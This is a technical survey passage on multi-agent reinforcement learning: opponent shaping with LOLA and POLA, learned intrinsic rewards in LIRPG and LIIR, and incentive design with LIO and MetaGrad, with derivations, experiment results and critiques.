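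These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original code, one of which always gave the coin to the red agent when both agents reached it at the same time. They report that the bugs make the original results irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to defect, and trying eight inner step sizes made little difference. This does not directly test the original claim, because Zhao and colleagues also used a different network, shorter episodes and a later version of LOLA.

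### Inferring the opponent's parameters

A LOLA agent without access to θ² can fit a model to the other agent's behaviour. It chooses the parameters that make the observed actions most likely:

θ̂² = argmax over θ of Σₜ log π(aₜ² | sₜ; θ).

Estimating the other agent's policy parameters θ² is an ordinary classification problem, with states as inputs and the other agent's actions as labels. The agent uses the estimate θ̂² in place of θ² in the LOLA update, and keeps refitting it on recent play because the other agent is learning. The agent still has to know or assume the other agent's rewards and learning rule.

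Foerster and colleagues attribute the weaker Coin Game result to extra variance and bias in the gradient. Each finite sample of actions gives a slightly different fit, which adds variance. The bias arises because the update is a nonlinear function of the fitted parameters θ̂², so errors in the fit do not generally average out. A fit to past play also lags behind an opponent that is still changing.

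Even unlimited data on observed actions would not identify θ². Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, gives different parameters but exactly the same behaviour. Other changes to the weights can also leave the policy unchanged while altering its gradients.

### Same policy, different update

Zhao and colleagues showed that this ambiguity matters even when every parameter is known. They set up two neural networks with the same architecture and cooperation probabilities but different weights. After a single LOLA update, the two networks had very different policies.

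For example, suppose agent 2 cooperates in some state with probability σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Agent 2 could adjust z directly, or it could adjust a parameter w with z = 2w. The gradient with respect to w is twice as large, and each unit of change in w moves z by two units, so a learning step with the same η moves z four times as far. Agent 1's shaping term also becomes four times as large, while its direct term stays the same. This shifts the balance between immediate reward and influence, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

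Dividing η by four would fix the problem in this example, but no single correction would work for a neural network, because its weights affect many states at once and by different amounts.

To isolate the effect, Zhao and colleagues went back to policies with five parameters, one for each state, and changed only the coordinates. They took the parameter for the state in which an agent has just cooperated and the other has defected, and subtracted twice its value from each of the other four. This transformation is reversible, so the agents could still represent every policy, including tit-for-tat, but LOLA never found it in the new coordinates.

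### POLA's penalty on policy change

Proximal LOLA, or POLA, limits how far a policy can move in terms of behaviour instead of parameters. Let D(θ, ϑ) measure the difference between the action probabilities produced by the current parameters θ and by candidate new ones ϑ. For each candidate ϑ¹, agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will move to

θ²′(ϑ¹) = argmax over ϑ² of [ V²(ϑ¹, ϑ²) − β₂ D(θ², ϑ²) ],

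and then chooses its own new parameters:

θ¹ ← argmax over ϑ¹ of [ V¹(ϑ¹, θ²′(ϑ¹)) − β₁ D(θ¹, ϑ¹) ].

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the penalties. Both the returns and the penalties depend only on how the policies behave, so policies that have different parameters but behave the same before the update also behave the same after it. Zhao and colleagues prove this assuming that each maximum is unique.

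LOLA approximates POLA. If both agents maximise a linear approximation of the return minus the squared distance between their old and new parameters, each update becomes an ordinary gradient step, and POLA becomes the version of LOLA that differentiates F directly.

The exact maximisation is usually intractable. One practical version, outer POLA, predicts an ordinary gradient step for agent 2 and takes repeated gradient steps on agent 1's penalised objective until convergence. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the five states. Outer POLA is only approximately independent of the parameterisation because agent 2's predicted step is still an ordinary gradient step.

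Zhao and colleagues compared the methods using exact returns, with 20 runs for each setting and payoffs equivalent to those in the original LOLA experiment. The table gives the average probability of cooperating at the start and after each possible outcome.

| Update | Policy | Start | Both cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
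| Naive | Five parameters | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Five parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Transformed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Outer POLA | Five parameters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA | Transformed | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Outer POLA | Neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

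Zhao and colleagues tuned LOLA's step sizes and used the exact gradient of F instead of the two-term rule. Their LOLA agents learned perfect tit-for-tat when each policy had five untransformed parameters, a cleaner result than in the original experiment. Agents trained with the same algorithm mostly defected when their policies were neural networks.

How badly LOLA failed depended on the payoffs. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the benefit of cooperation, LOLA's networks cooperated at most 6% of the time in any state. When they raised the benefit slightly above its original level, the networks cooperated 65% of the time at the start and 88% after mutual cooperation.

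POLA's networks reciprocated far more often, but their policies were more forgiving than tit-for-tat. After cooperating with a defector, they cooperated again 45% of the time on average, whereas tit-for-tat never does. Zhao and colleagues counted agents as having found tit-for-tat if their joint reward was high and they cooperated less than 65% of the time after the other agent defected, so policies this forgiving could qualify.

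A further experiment kept the agents' own five-parameter policies and changed only their model of the opponent. LOLA agents still learned to reciprocate when they modelled the opponent with a neural network, but a transformed five-parameter model again led to defection. POLA agents reciprocated with every opponent model. Zhao and colleagues assumed unlimited data for fitting the models, so the failure came from the parameterisation, not from noise in the fit. They think a network does less harm as an opponent model than as the agent's own policy because the opponent's predicted step usually points towards defection anyway, whereas the agent has to discover reciprocity through its own updates.

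### POLA with sampled play

POLA-DiCE estimates the same kind of update from sampled episodes. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a prisoner's dilemma, using recurrent networks that could remember the whole history of play. Over ten runs, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that always defects. LOLA-DiCE agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to defect permanently. In the corrected Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative reward. Fitting an opponent model made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma and reduced cooperation slightly in the Coin Game.

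Each POLA update in these experiments used 1.2 million simulated episodes. An update consisted of 200 outer steps, and each outer step used three batches of 2,000 episodes, two to predict the opponent's learning and one for the agent's own step. A single Coin Game run took about a day on one graphics processor.

Later work has confirmed POLA's basic results and found limits. Lee and colleagues' implementation of outer POLA matched the original code to within 10⁻⁹ and reproduced its published results. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) retrained POLA on the Coin Game as a baseline for its own method, which avoids second derivatives. On the standard 3×3 grid, POLA averaged −0.03 against an opponent that always defects, so it was hard to exploit. On every larger grid, no POLA run reached the strongest of three performance thresholds, which required both cooperation with a fellow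 learner and resistance to a defector. *LOQA* used POLA's original settings for all grid sizes, so better tuning might improve its results on the larger ones.

The global search that Foerster and colleagues had worried about succeeds against POLA. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) froze trained POLA agents and used tree search to approximate the best reply to them in the Coin Game. The search earned a higher return than full cooperation would have. POLA predicts only a few learning steps, so its training does not prepare it for an opponent that optimises much further.

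Lee and colleagues tested both methods in a tournament with far less data. The LOLA and POLA agents knew both players' payoffs but had to infer the opponent's policy from its actions, with one 20-round match between updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA finished second of nine methods and POLA fifth. When each played a copy of itself, LOLA scored 0.43 and POLA scored 0.06, on a scale from the worst method (0) to the best (1).

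This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues' comparison, because POLA's policies here had one parameter per state, a setting in which LOLA already works well. Zhao and colleagues also used far more data, fitting their opponent models to 400,000 episodes between updates.

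## How does LIIR add a level above the actor and critic?

Du and colleagues adapted LIIR's learned rewards from LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), a single-agent method Zheng and colleagues published a year earlier.

### LIRPG: a learned reward for one agent

Zheng and colleagues call the task's own reward extrinsic and the learned reward added to it intrinsic. They build on the optimal rewards framework of Singh and colleagues (2010), which defines the best intrinsic reward as the one that leads a particular agent, learning in a particular environment, to earn the most extrinsic reward. A second reward is useful only because learners have limited data and computation. It can compensate for some of these limits, for example by giving feedback sooner than the task does.

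Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through possible reward functions, which is feasible only for small sets. Later methods trained the reward by gradient ascent, but only for agents that choose actions by planning with a fixed search procedure. LIRPG extended gradient training to agents that are themselves learning.

Let r be the task reward, ρ(s, a) the learned reward with parameters φ, and λ the weight on the learned reward. The policy climbs the mixed return

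W(φ, θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + λρₜ) ],

where ρₜ is short for ρ(sₜ, aₜ). The reward parameters φ follow the gradient of the task return alone,

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ].

After an episode, the agent makes an ordinary policy gradient step on the mixed rewards:

θ′ = θ + δ Σₜ Gₜ ∇_θ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where Gₜ = Σₖ≥ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ (rₖ + λρₖ).

(Zheng and colleagues leave out the factor γᵗ in front of each term, as many implementations do.)

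The learned reward affects J only by changing θ′, so the chain rule gives

∇_φ J = (∇_φ θ′) ∇_θ′ J.

The second factor is the policy gradient for the task reward at the updated parameters. To find the first factor, differentiate the formula for θ′. The calculation treats the old parameters θ and the recorded task rewards as constants, so only the learned rewards contribute:

∇_φ θ′ = δλ Σₜ (Σₖ≥ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ ∇_φ ρₖ) (∇_θ log π(aₜ | sₜ))ᵀ.

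Multiplying the two factors turns each ∇_θ log π into a single number,

cₜ = ∇_θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · ∇_θ′ J.

This number is positive if making action aₜ more likely would raise the task return. Grouping the terms by learned reward then gives

∇_φ J = δλ Σₖ (Σₜ≤ₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ cₜ) ∇_φ ρₖ.

The outer update therefore raises the learned reward at step k if the action at that step and those shortly before it mostly helped with the task. The earlier actions count because a reward at step k also reinforces them.

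In principle, estimating ∇_θ′ J requires a new episode with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode with an importance-sampling correction, so each iteration consists of one episode, one policy update and one reward update with its own step size β.

The full agent has four networks. The lower level consists of a policy and a critic for the mixed return. The upper level consists of the reward function and a second critic, which estimates the task return and is used only to train the reward function.

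Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to an actor-critic agent playing 15 Atari games and to another policy gradient method controlling simulated robots. They ran each Atari game five times, for 50 million time steps per run. Learned rewards improved performance on most of these tasks. The Atari comparison somewhat favored LIRPG, because Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of two extra settings and plotted the best results, while the baseline kept its standard settings.

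LIIR kept LIRPG's calculation, which looks ahead only one policy update. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extended that calculation to multiple updates. Its algorithm updates the policy N times using the learned reward before each update to the reward itself, and uses a lifetime value function to account for the return over the rest of the agent's training.

### Individual rewards and proxy critics

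When a team shares a single reward, each agent also has to work out how much its own action contributed, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose two agents on a number line must reach a target. At every step, each moves one unit closer or one unit further away, and the team reward is the total reduction in distance. If agent 1 moves closer and agent 2 moves away, the reward is zero, and both agents receive this same feedback even though one acted well and the other badly.

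LIIR gives each agent i a learned reward ρⁱ, which depends on that agent's observation and action. Adding it to the team reward r gives the agent's proxy return:

Rₜⁱ = Σₗ γˡ (rₜ₊ₗ + λρⁱₜ₊ₗ), summed over l = 0, 1, 2, …

The proxy critic V̂ⁱ estimates this return for agent i. LIIR uses its estimates only to update agent i's policy, because maximising the learned rewards is not a goal in itself. A separate team critic V̂ uses the state of the whole environment to estimate the return from the real team reward, and LIIR uses these estimates to train the reward functions.

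This arrangement is usually called centralised training with decentralised execution. The critics may use information from the whole team during training, but each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations. After training, the team no longer needs the critics or the learned rewards.

Let J now be the expected team return and Wⁱ the expected proxy return of agent i. The two-level objective is to

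maximise J(θ¹, …, θⁿ) over φ, subject to each θⁱ maximising Wⁱ.

If the agents could always find the best joint policy for the rewards they receive, setting every learned reward to zero would maximise this objective. A nonzero learned reward can help only because real agents learn slowly, from noisy data, and may settle on a joint policy that no single agent can improve alone. Like LIRPG, LIIR replaces full maximisation in the inner problem with a single gradient step.

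### The algorithm step by step

One iteration of LIIR goes as follows:

1. The agents play with their current policies, and the program records their observations, actions and team rewards.
2. For each agent and time step, the program computes the learned reward and the proxy advantage, Aⁱ = r + λρⁱ + γV̂ⁱ(next observation) − V̂ⁱ(current observation).
3. Each agent updates its policy using its own proxy advantage: θ′ⁱ = θⁱ + δ Σₜ Aₜⁱ ∇ log πⁱ.
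4. The program computes the team advantage, A = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), and uses it to estimate ∇J with respect to each θ′ⁱ.
5. It multiplies this gradient by the derivative of θ′ⁱ with respect to the reward parameters φⁱ, then moves φⁱ in the resulting direction with step size β.
6. It updates the proxy critics and the team critic to fit the returns they estimate.

The derivative in the fifth step is simpler than in LIRPG. The proxy critic has its own parameters, which the calculation holds constant, so φⁱ enters the proxy advantage only through the immediate reward:

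∇_φⁱ θ′ⁱ = δλ Σₜ ∇_φⁱ ρₜⁱ (∇ log πⁱ(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ))ᵀ.

LIIR therefore adjusts each learned reward only according to the action it accompanies. LIRPG's derivation, which uses full returns, also adjusts each reward according to earlier actions.

The number-line example shows how this separates the agents. Each agent moves closer with probability one half, which the logistic function computes from the number θⁱ. The slope of the expected team reward in each θⁱ is 0.5. Suppose agent 1 moves closer and agent 2 moves away in the first round, while all learned rewards and critic values are still zero. The team reward is zero, so neither policy changes.

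The reward functions do change. For agent 1's move, ∇ log π is 0.5, and multiplying it by the slope gives 0.25. For agent 2's move, ∇ log π is −0.5, which gives −0.25. LIIR therefore raises agent 1's reward for moving closer and lowers agent 2's reward for moving away. If the same round occurs again, agent 1's proxy reward is slightly positive and agent 2's is slightly negative, although the team reward is still zero.

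This calculation used the exact slope of the team return. In practice, the slope must be estimated from the team critic and sampled play, so errors in the estimate also affect the learned rewards.

### Whose learning step does LIIR differentiate?

LIIR differentiates through each agent's own learning step with respect to the parameters of that agent's reward. The learned reward ρⁱ is used only in agent i's proxy critic, and that critic is used only to update agent i's policy. If every agent has separate reward parameters, the derivative of another agent's updated policy parameters θ′ʲ with respect to agent i's reward parameters φⁱ is therefore zero.

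Parameter sharing changes this. Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, describe LIIR's learned rewards as having shared parameters. A single set φ then influences every agent's update, and its gradient is a sum over the team:

∇_φ J = Σᵢ (∇_φ θ′ⁱ) ∇_θ′ⁱ J.

The agents in LIIR's StarCraft experiments also shared their policy parameters. With shared parameters, the proxy gradients of all agents combine into one update of one network, so a reward for one agent's action also changes how its teammates behave in similar situations.

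A LIIR agent computes an ordinary policy gradient against its teammates' current policies, like a naive learner with an altered reward, so it does not anticipate their updates. Only the training of the reward functions accounts for policy updates. J depends on all the updated policies, so the exact gradient reflects how agent i's new policy works with its teammates' new ones.

A longer inner loop would bring back the influence between learners. Suppose the program differentiated through two policy updates instead of one. Agent i's reward would change its policy in the first update, and the changed policy would alter the gradient that agent j follows in the second. The derivative of agent j's parameters with respect to φⁱ would then contain

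δ² (∇_φⁱ∇ᵢWⁱ)(∇ᵢ∇ⱼWʲ).

The last factor is the same kind of mixed second derivative as in LOLA's shaping term. LIIR omits it by stopping after one step, which saves the computation needed to estimate it.

### What can the learned reward add?

The reward functions learn only from the team reward, so they contain no new information about the task. What they can do is store and reuse what earlier gradients revealed. To see this, write M for the mixed second derivative of the proxy return, as in the general meta-gradient formula, and g for the gradient of the team return at the updated policies. The reward update is then

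Δφ = βδMg.

If M changes little before the next iteration, the new reward parameters shift the next policy step by about

δMᵀΔφ = βδ²MᵀMg.

The matrix MᵀM is positive semidefinite, so this shift never points against g. The learned reward therefore acts somewhat like momentum, which adds a fraction of previous gradients to each new step. Unlike momentum, it can generalise, because a reward network trained in one situation also gives rewards in similar ones.

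LIIR has a serious limitation in tasks with very sparse rewards. If the agents never obtain any team reward, g is zero and the reward functions get no learning signal. LIIR can help distribute credit for a success the team has already had, but it isn't a method for finding the first one.

The learned reward can also bias the policy, since the agents are trained to increase Wⁱ rather than J. Amato describes LIIR's rewards as changing how credit is distributed without changing what is optimised. This is true of the objective, but the algorithm guarantees it only under a further condition. When both levels stop changing, the reward update gives Mg = 0. This implies g = 0 only if M maps no nonzero direction in policy space to zero, which requires a flexible reward function with at least as many parameters as the policy. With a more restricted reward function, training could stop at a policy that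 updates using the team reward alone would still improve.

### The StarCraft tests

Du and colleagues tested LIIR on four battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The team has three marines in 3M and eight in 8M. In 2S3Z, it has two stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three zealots, which fight at close range. In 3S5Z, it has three stalkers and five zealots. The enemy has as many units as the team in each battle. D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* rates 3M, 8M and 2S3Z easy and 3S5Z hard.

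The baselines were:

- Independent Q-learning and independent actor-critic, in which each agent has its own value estimates.
- Central-V, an actor-critic method with one critic for the whole team.
- COMA, whose central critic compares an agent's action with the alternatives it had.
- QMIX, which combines the agents' action values into a value for the team.

LIIR outperformed these methods. Du and colleagues attributed its strong result on 3S5Z to the greater variety of behaviour the battle requires. Independent actor-critic is the most informative comparison because it is essentially LIIR with λ set to zero, where each agent has its own critic and every critic estimates the team's return.

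The experiments used λ = 0.01, step sizes of 0.0005 for both the policy and the reward function, and batches of 32, so the factor δλ in the outer gradient is 0.000005. Under plain gradient ascent, such a small factor would make the reward functions change very slowly. Optimisers that rescale each gradient by its recent size, such as Adam, largely cancel this factor.

Du and colleagues also tried other values of λ and found little difference in the results, possibly because the reward network can make up for a smaller λ by producing larger rewards. This finding would be better evidence of whether the learned reward matters if the values tried included some very close to zero.

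These battles later proved a weak test of coordination. Algorithms now win nearly every battle on SMAC, and a policy that receives only the current time step as input can win a non-trivial share of battles on many of its maps. According to Amato, newer methods often outperform LIIR.

### What did the reviewers object to?

NeurIPS (2019) accepted LIIR and published the paper's three reviews. All three reviewers saw limited novelty. One called the method "a straightforward application" of LIRPG to each agent, and another pointed to earlier work on optimal rewards for cooperative agents.

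Du and colleagues acknowledged that LIRPG had inspired the technical part, but replied that the individual rewards, the proxy value functions and the two-level formulation were new, and that the link between one team return and many individual rewards was not obvious. They distinguished LIIR from the earlier cooperative work by its centralised training and use of meta-gradients.

The reviewers were largely right about the gradient, since with separate parameters, each agent's reward update is LIRPG's chain rule applied to the team return. LIIR's own contribution is to use one critic per agent to train that agent's policy and a central critic to train all the rewards.

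One reviewer also objected that many of the plotted reward curves overlapped, even though the paper argued that individual rewards would produce more varied behaviour. Du and colleagues replied that most agents might have similar observations and so receive similar rewards.

That is expected from a shared reward network, which must give the same reward for the same observation and action. Such a network can still produce useful differences. In the number-line example, it could reward moving closer and penalise moving away, so agents that acted differently would receive different rewards. But where the curves coincide, the learned reward has only changed the team's common reward, without distributing credit among the agents.

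To show that the learned rewards were meaningful, Du and colleagues collected the reward for attacking whenever a unit's health was below 50%, over 100 test episodes. They reported a cosine similarity between these rewards and the units' health of 0.55 in 2S3Z and 0.67 in 3M. They concluded that the reward for attacking is generally low when health is low, which would encourage weak units to retreat.

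These numbers are poor evidence for that conclusion. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers without subtracting their averages, so it can be high even when the lists are unrelated. If health were spread evenly between 0 and 50% and the reward were always the same positive number, the cosine similarity would be about 0.87. A correlation coefficient, which does subtract the averages, would have been a better test.

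The reviewers also asked for tasks outside StarCraft, and Du and colleagues added a small game called 1D pursuit. Two agents start with integers x and y, and each can add one to its integer, subtract one or leave it unchanged. The team reward is inversely proportional to |z − x| + |z − y|, where z is the target. Du and colleagues labelled moves towards the target good and moves away from it bad, then plotted the learned rewards for both kinds of move from 100 episodes. They judged these rewards reasonable.

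The game has an obvious right answer, so it shows credit assignment more clearly than the StarCraft rewards do. It is also an easy case, because an agent's best move does not depend on its teammate's and every move by either agent immediately affects the team reward.

The meta-reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper said this experiment helped clarify how the agents learn different rewards, and considered the method well motivated and the paper a valuable contribution.

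A reviewer asked whether LIIR would suit competitive games. Du and colleagues thought the extension would be simple, because a competitive game should also have some global score that the outer level could use. But a zero-sum game has no common return to maximise, so the designer would have to decide whose interests the score represents.

### Successors that still differentiate through the update

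Later methods kept LIIR's individual rewards, but only some trained them the same way. The closest successor from 2025 is CoDiCon (Competitive Diversity through Constructive Conflict), by Mai and colleagues. They argue that LIIR does not account for the benefits of moderate competition within a team, and that learning individual rewards directly makes the search space too large.

CoDiCon therefore uses a central ranking module, which gives the agents deliberately unequal rewards. It has two updates for the reward parameters:

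- The first pulls the rewards towards a fixed sequence and spreads them apart. The sequence is random at the start of training, with 20% positive and 80% negative values.
- The second is LIIR's outer update. It differentiates the team return through the policy step, although the policy step now comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy moves in one update.

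The first update contains no measure of how well an agent performed. Only the second connects the ranking to the team's success.

The outer update in the published algorithm is approximate because it differentiates with respect to reward parameters that did not produce the policy step. The policy step uses the old parameters, and the ranking update changes them before the outer update runs. The printed derivative also counts λ twice, once in front and once inside the mixed reward, but this only rescales the gradient.

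Mai and colleagues report that CoDiCon outperforms LIIR and other baselines on SMAC and on a simulated football game. These results support the method as a whole, but the comparison with LIIR doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because CoDiCon also differs from LIIR in its use of PPO and its reward module.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies LIRPG itself to multi-agent learning. It adds LIRPG's learned reward to a multi-agent version of PPO, both alone and together with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The combination addresses sparse rewards because the team can earn the bonus without having succeeded before. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds after tuning.

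For single agents, *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) applies the chain rule through policies trained on intrinsic rewards.

### Successors that train the rewards another way

*AIIR-MIX* (2023) generates the individual rewards with an attention mechanism that estimates how strongly each pair of agents is related. A mixing network then combines these rewards with the team reward, replacing LIIR's fixed weight λ. As in LIIR, each agent's critic directs that agent's policy.

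In 2025, two methods derived the rewards from outside knowledge instead of a meta-gradient. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents LIGHT, which rewards agents for acting in line with rules extracted from recorded play using decision trees. On the 3M map, for example, one rule favours moving when a unit's health is below 15 or it cannot attack. An agent's reward is the negative distance between its preferences over actions and those of the rule.

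LIGHT learns action values and has no separate actor, so it has no policy gradient step to differentiate through. This makes it simpler, and its rules can guide a team that has not yet won a battle. But LIGHT trains the team's value estimate on the team reward plus the average individual reward, with no outer level to correct a rule that harms the team. Wu and colleagues convert the rules into probabilities to allow for some imprecision. They report better results than their baselines, including LIIR.

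*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) trains its individual rewards on rankings by a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in tasks that include a rescue exercise for two agents. In one recorded episode, an agent received positive rewards for turning or moving towards the right target, well before it saved anyone, and negative rewards when it did nothing useful while its teammate made progress.

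This reward depends on the language model's judgement of good teamwork, whereas LIIR's depends on whether an updated policy earns more team reward. The language model can provide useful feedback from the first episode, while LIIR needs some team reward before it can start learning. However, LIIR's outer update can correct a reward function that trains agents to behave in ways that earn less team reward.

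## What changes when the outer level belongs to another agent?

LIIR trains its reward functions to benefit the same team whose policies they change. The two levels can also belong to agents with separate interests, where one agent sets a payment, a tax or a rule and another learns under it. Like a LOLA agent, the outer agent then gains through another agent's learning, but it does not have to influence that learning through its own behaviour.

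### Paying other agents

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), which gives every agent a policy and a separate payment function. The policy, with parameters θⁱ, chooses the agent's actions. The payment function, with parameters φⁱ, takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and returns a non-negative reward for each of those agents.

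Let ρⁱʲ be the payment from agent i to agent j. Agent j learns from its own reward plus all the payments it receives:

θ′ʲ = θʲ + δ Σₜ Gₜʲ ∇ log πʲ(aₜʲ | oₜʲ), where Gₜʲ = Σₖ≥ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ (rₖʲ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ρₖⁱʲ).

The payment function maximises agent i's own return at the updated policies, minus a cost for paying:

Vⁱ(θ′) − c Lⁱ, where Lⁱ = Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρₜⁱʲ.

Its gradient is a sum over the recipients,

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∇_φⁱ θ′ʲ) ∇_θ′ʲ Vⁱ(θ′) − c ∇_φⁱ Lⁱ,

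with

∇_φⁱ θ′ʲ = δ Σₜ (Σₖ≥ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ ∇_φⁱ ρₖⁱʲ) (∇ log πʲ(aₜʲ | oₜʲ))ᵀ.

This is the same chain rule as in LIRPG, but each level belongs to a different agent. In LIIR with separate reward parameters, agent i's reward function changes only agent i's policy, whereas in LIO it changes only other agents' policies, because no agent can reward itself.

One iteration of training has four steps:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and payment functions.
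2. Each agent updates its policy using its own rewards and the payments it received.
3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent uses its return in the second episode to update its payment function.

LOLA computes its shaping term before the opponent updates its policy, whereas LIO uses a second episode collected after the recipients of its incentives have updated theirs. Yang, Li and colleagues also tested a version that reweighted the first episode instead of collecting a second. In that version, the agent giving incentives earned less reward and gave away more than necessary.

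### What a payment is worth

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's corrections vanish because neither player's choice affects the slope of the other's payoff. Payments let one player change that slope. If agent 1 pays agent 2 φ_C for cooperating and φ_D for defecting, the slope of agent 2's total reward in q, its probability of cooperating, is φ_C − φ_D − 1, and agent 2's learning step is δ times that slope.

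Raising q by one unit increases agent 1's expected reward by 2. If giving incentives doesn't reduce agent 1's own reward, its gradient is therefore 2δ in φ_C and −2δ in φ_D. Agent 1 raises φ_C and lowers φ_D until the difference between them exceeds 1, after which agent 2 learns to cooperate. Yang, Li and colleagues used this argument to prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation.

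The proof leaves out the cost of giving rewards, and the prisoner's dilemma experiments also set c to zero. With a cost, the gradient in φ_C becomes 2δ − cq. If agent 1 lost as much reward as it gave (c = 1) and δ were 0.01, this gradient would be negative whenever agent 2 cooperated more than 2% of the time. Yet agent 1 would gain by giving slightly over 1 in exchange for cooperation worth 2. The gradient is negative anyway because it includes the whole cost of the reward but only the benefit from one small learning step.

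This probably explains why LIO is sensitive to c. Yang, Li and colleagues report that a large c drives all payments to zero before anyone has learned to respond to them, while c = 0 can lead to pointless payments. They used c = 0.0001 in their largest experiment. In another, they kept c at 1 but gave the cost its own optimiser with a step size one tenth as large.

### What LIO agents learned

In 20 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LIO agents came close to the cooperative joint reward of −2 per round. A LIO agent paired with an ordinary policy gradient learner rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself, which produced a joint reward near −3.

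Escape Room is a small game designed so that agents need to reward each other to succeed. An agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents pull a lever, and each lever-puller loses 1. The best possible total reward is 9 with two agents and one lever-puller, and 8 with three agents and two lever-pullers. LIO came close to both. Independent policy gradient learners ended with negative totals because they either stayed where they were or went straight to the closed door.

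Adding a "give reward" action to an ordinary learner or to LOLA worked only in some runs. Giving a reward changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes, after the recipient has learned from it, so the giver's return in the episode when it gives the reward is almost no evidence of whether doing so was worthwhile.

LIO normally has access to the recipients' parameters. A decentralised version instead fitted a model of each recipient's policy to that recipient's actions and differentiated through a simulated update of the model. This version also solved both games, though more slowly, and still required the other agents' observations and rewards.

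In another version of Escape Room, only one agent can leave, and the other can only pull the lever. The LIO payer earned nearly the maximum, but the lever-puller's average reward, including payments, was below zero, which is worse than if it had never moved. Once the lever-puller had learned to pull the lever and was exploring less, it often kept pulling even when the payment no longer covered the cost. Yang, Li and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others.

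The largest test was Cleanup, in which apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, and whoever is cleaning can't pick apples. One of the two LIO agents cleaned, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward came close to that of a single controller trained on the joint reward. Ordinary actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

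The incentive function became less accurate during training. Earlier on, the apple collector rewarded its partner much more for a successful cleaning shot than for a miss. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because its partner rarely missed by then, which left few misses to learn from.

### A designer for a whole population

LIO requires at least some agents to adopt its payment function. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, moved all payments to a central designer, which takes no part in the game and maximises a measure of social welfare, Vᴰ. The gradient has the same form, with one payment function and a sum over the entire population:

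Σᵢ (∇_φ θ′ⁱ) ∇_θ′ⁱ Vᴰ(θ′) − ∇_φ (cost of incentives).

MetaGrad uses each new batch of play both to evaluate the last policy update and to compute the next one. It differentiates through a copy of every agent's update, so it needs the agents' parameters and gradients or a fitted substitute for them. The agents' rewards must also be differentiable with respect to the incentive.

MetaGrad reached the best possible outcome in larger versions of Escape Room. With five agents and two lever-pullers, three agents earn 10 each, the other two lose 1 each, and the designer gives those two slightly more than 1 each as an incentive. Subtracting the losses and incentives leaves a total of about 26. With ten agents and five lever-pullers, the total is about 40. The main baseline, a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random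 seed as the search for its settings.

The second main test was a simulated economy in which agents of different skill gather materials, trade them and build houses. The designer sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and the proceeds are shared equally. Welfare is productivity multiplied by equality. Over four runs, MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than either the ordinary learning designer or US federal tax rates. Incomes were less equal than under the federal rates, but lower-skilled agents earned more, both before and after redistribution.

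Another set of runs started with agents that had already trained without taxes, and the designer's short horizon caused problems. In one run that Yang, Wang and colleagues examined closely, the designer first taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes were almost equal by episode 1,300. Measured welfare jumped because productivity had not yet reacted. By episode 8,900 the agents had largely stopped working, and the designer then had to lower taxes. Welfare recovered in that run, but in one of the four runs it dropped abruptly at around episode 150,000.

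MetaGrad differentiated through a single policy update in all these experiments. A tax that looks good after one update can look bad once people have fully adjusted to it.

### Differentiating through a best response

The alternative is to differentiate through the other agent's complete adjustment. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays its best response, θ²* = argmax V²(θ¹, θ²). The leader's gradient has to include how θ²* changes with θ¹.

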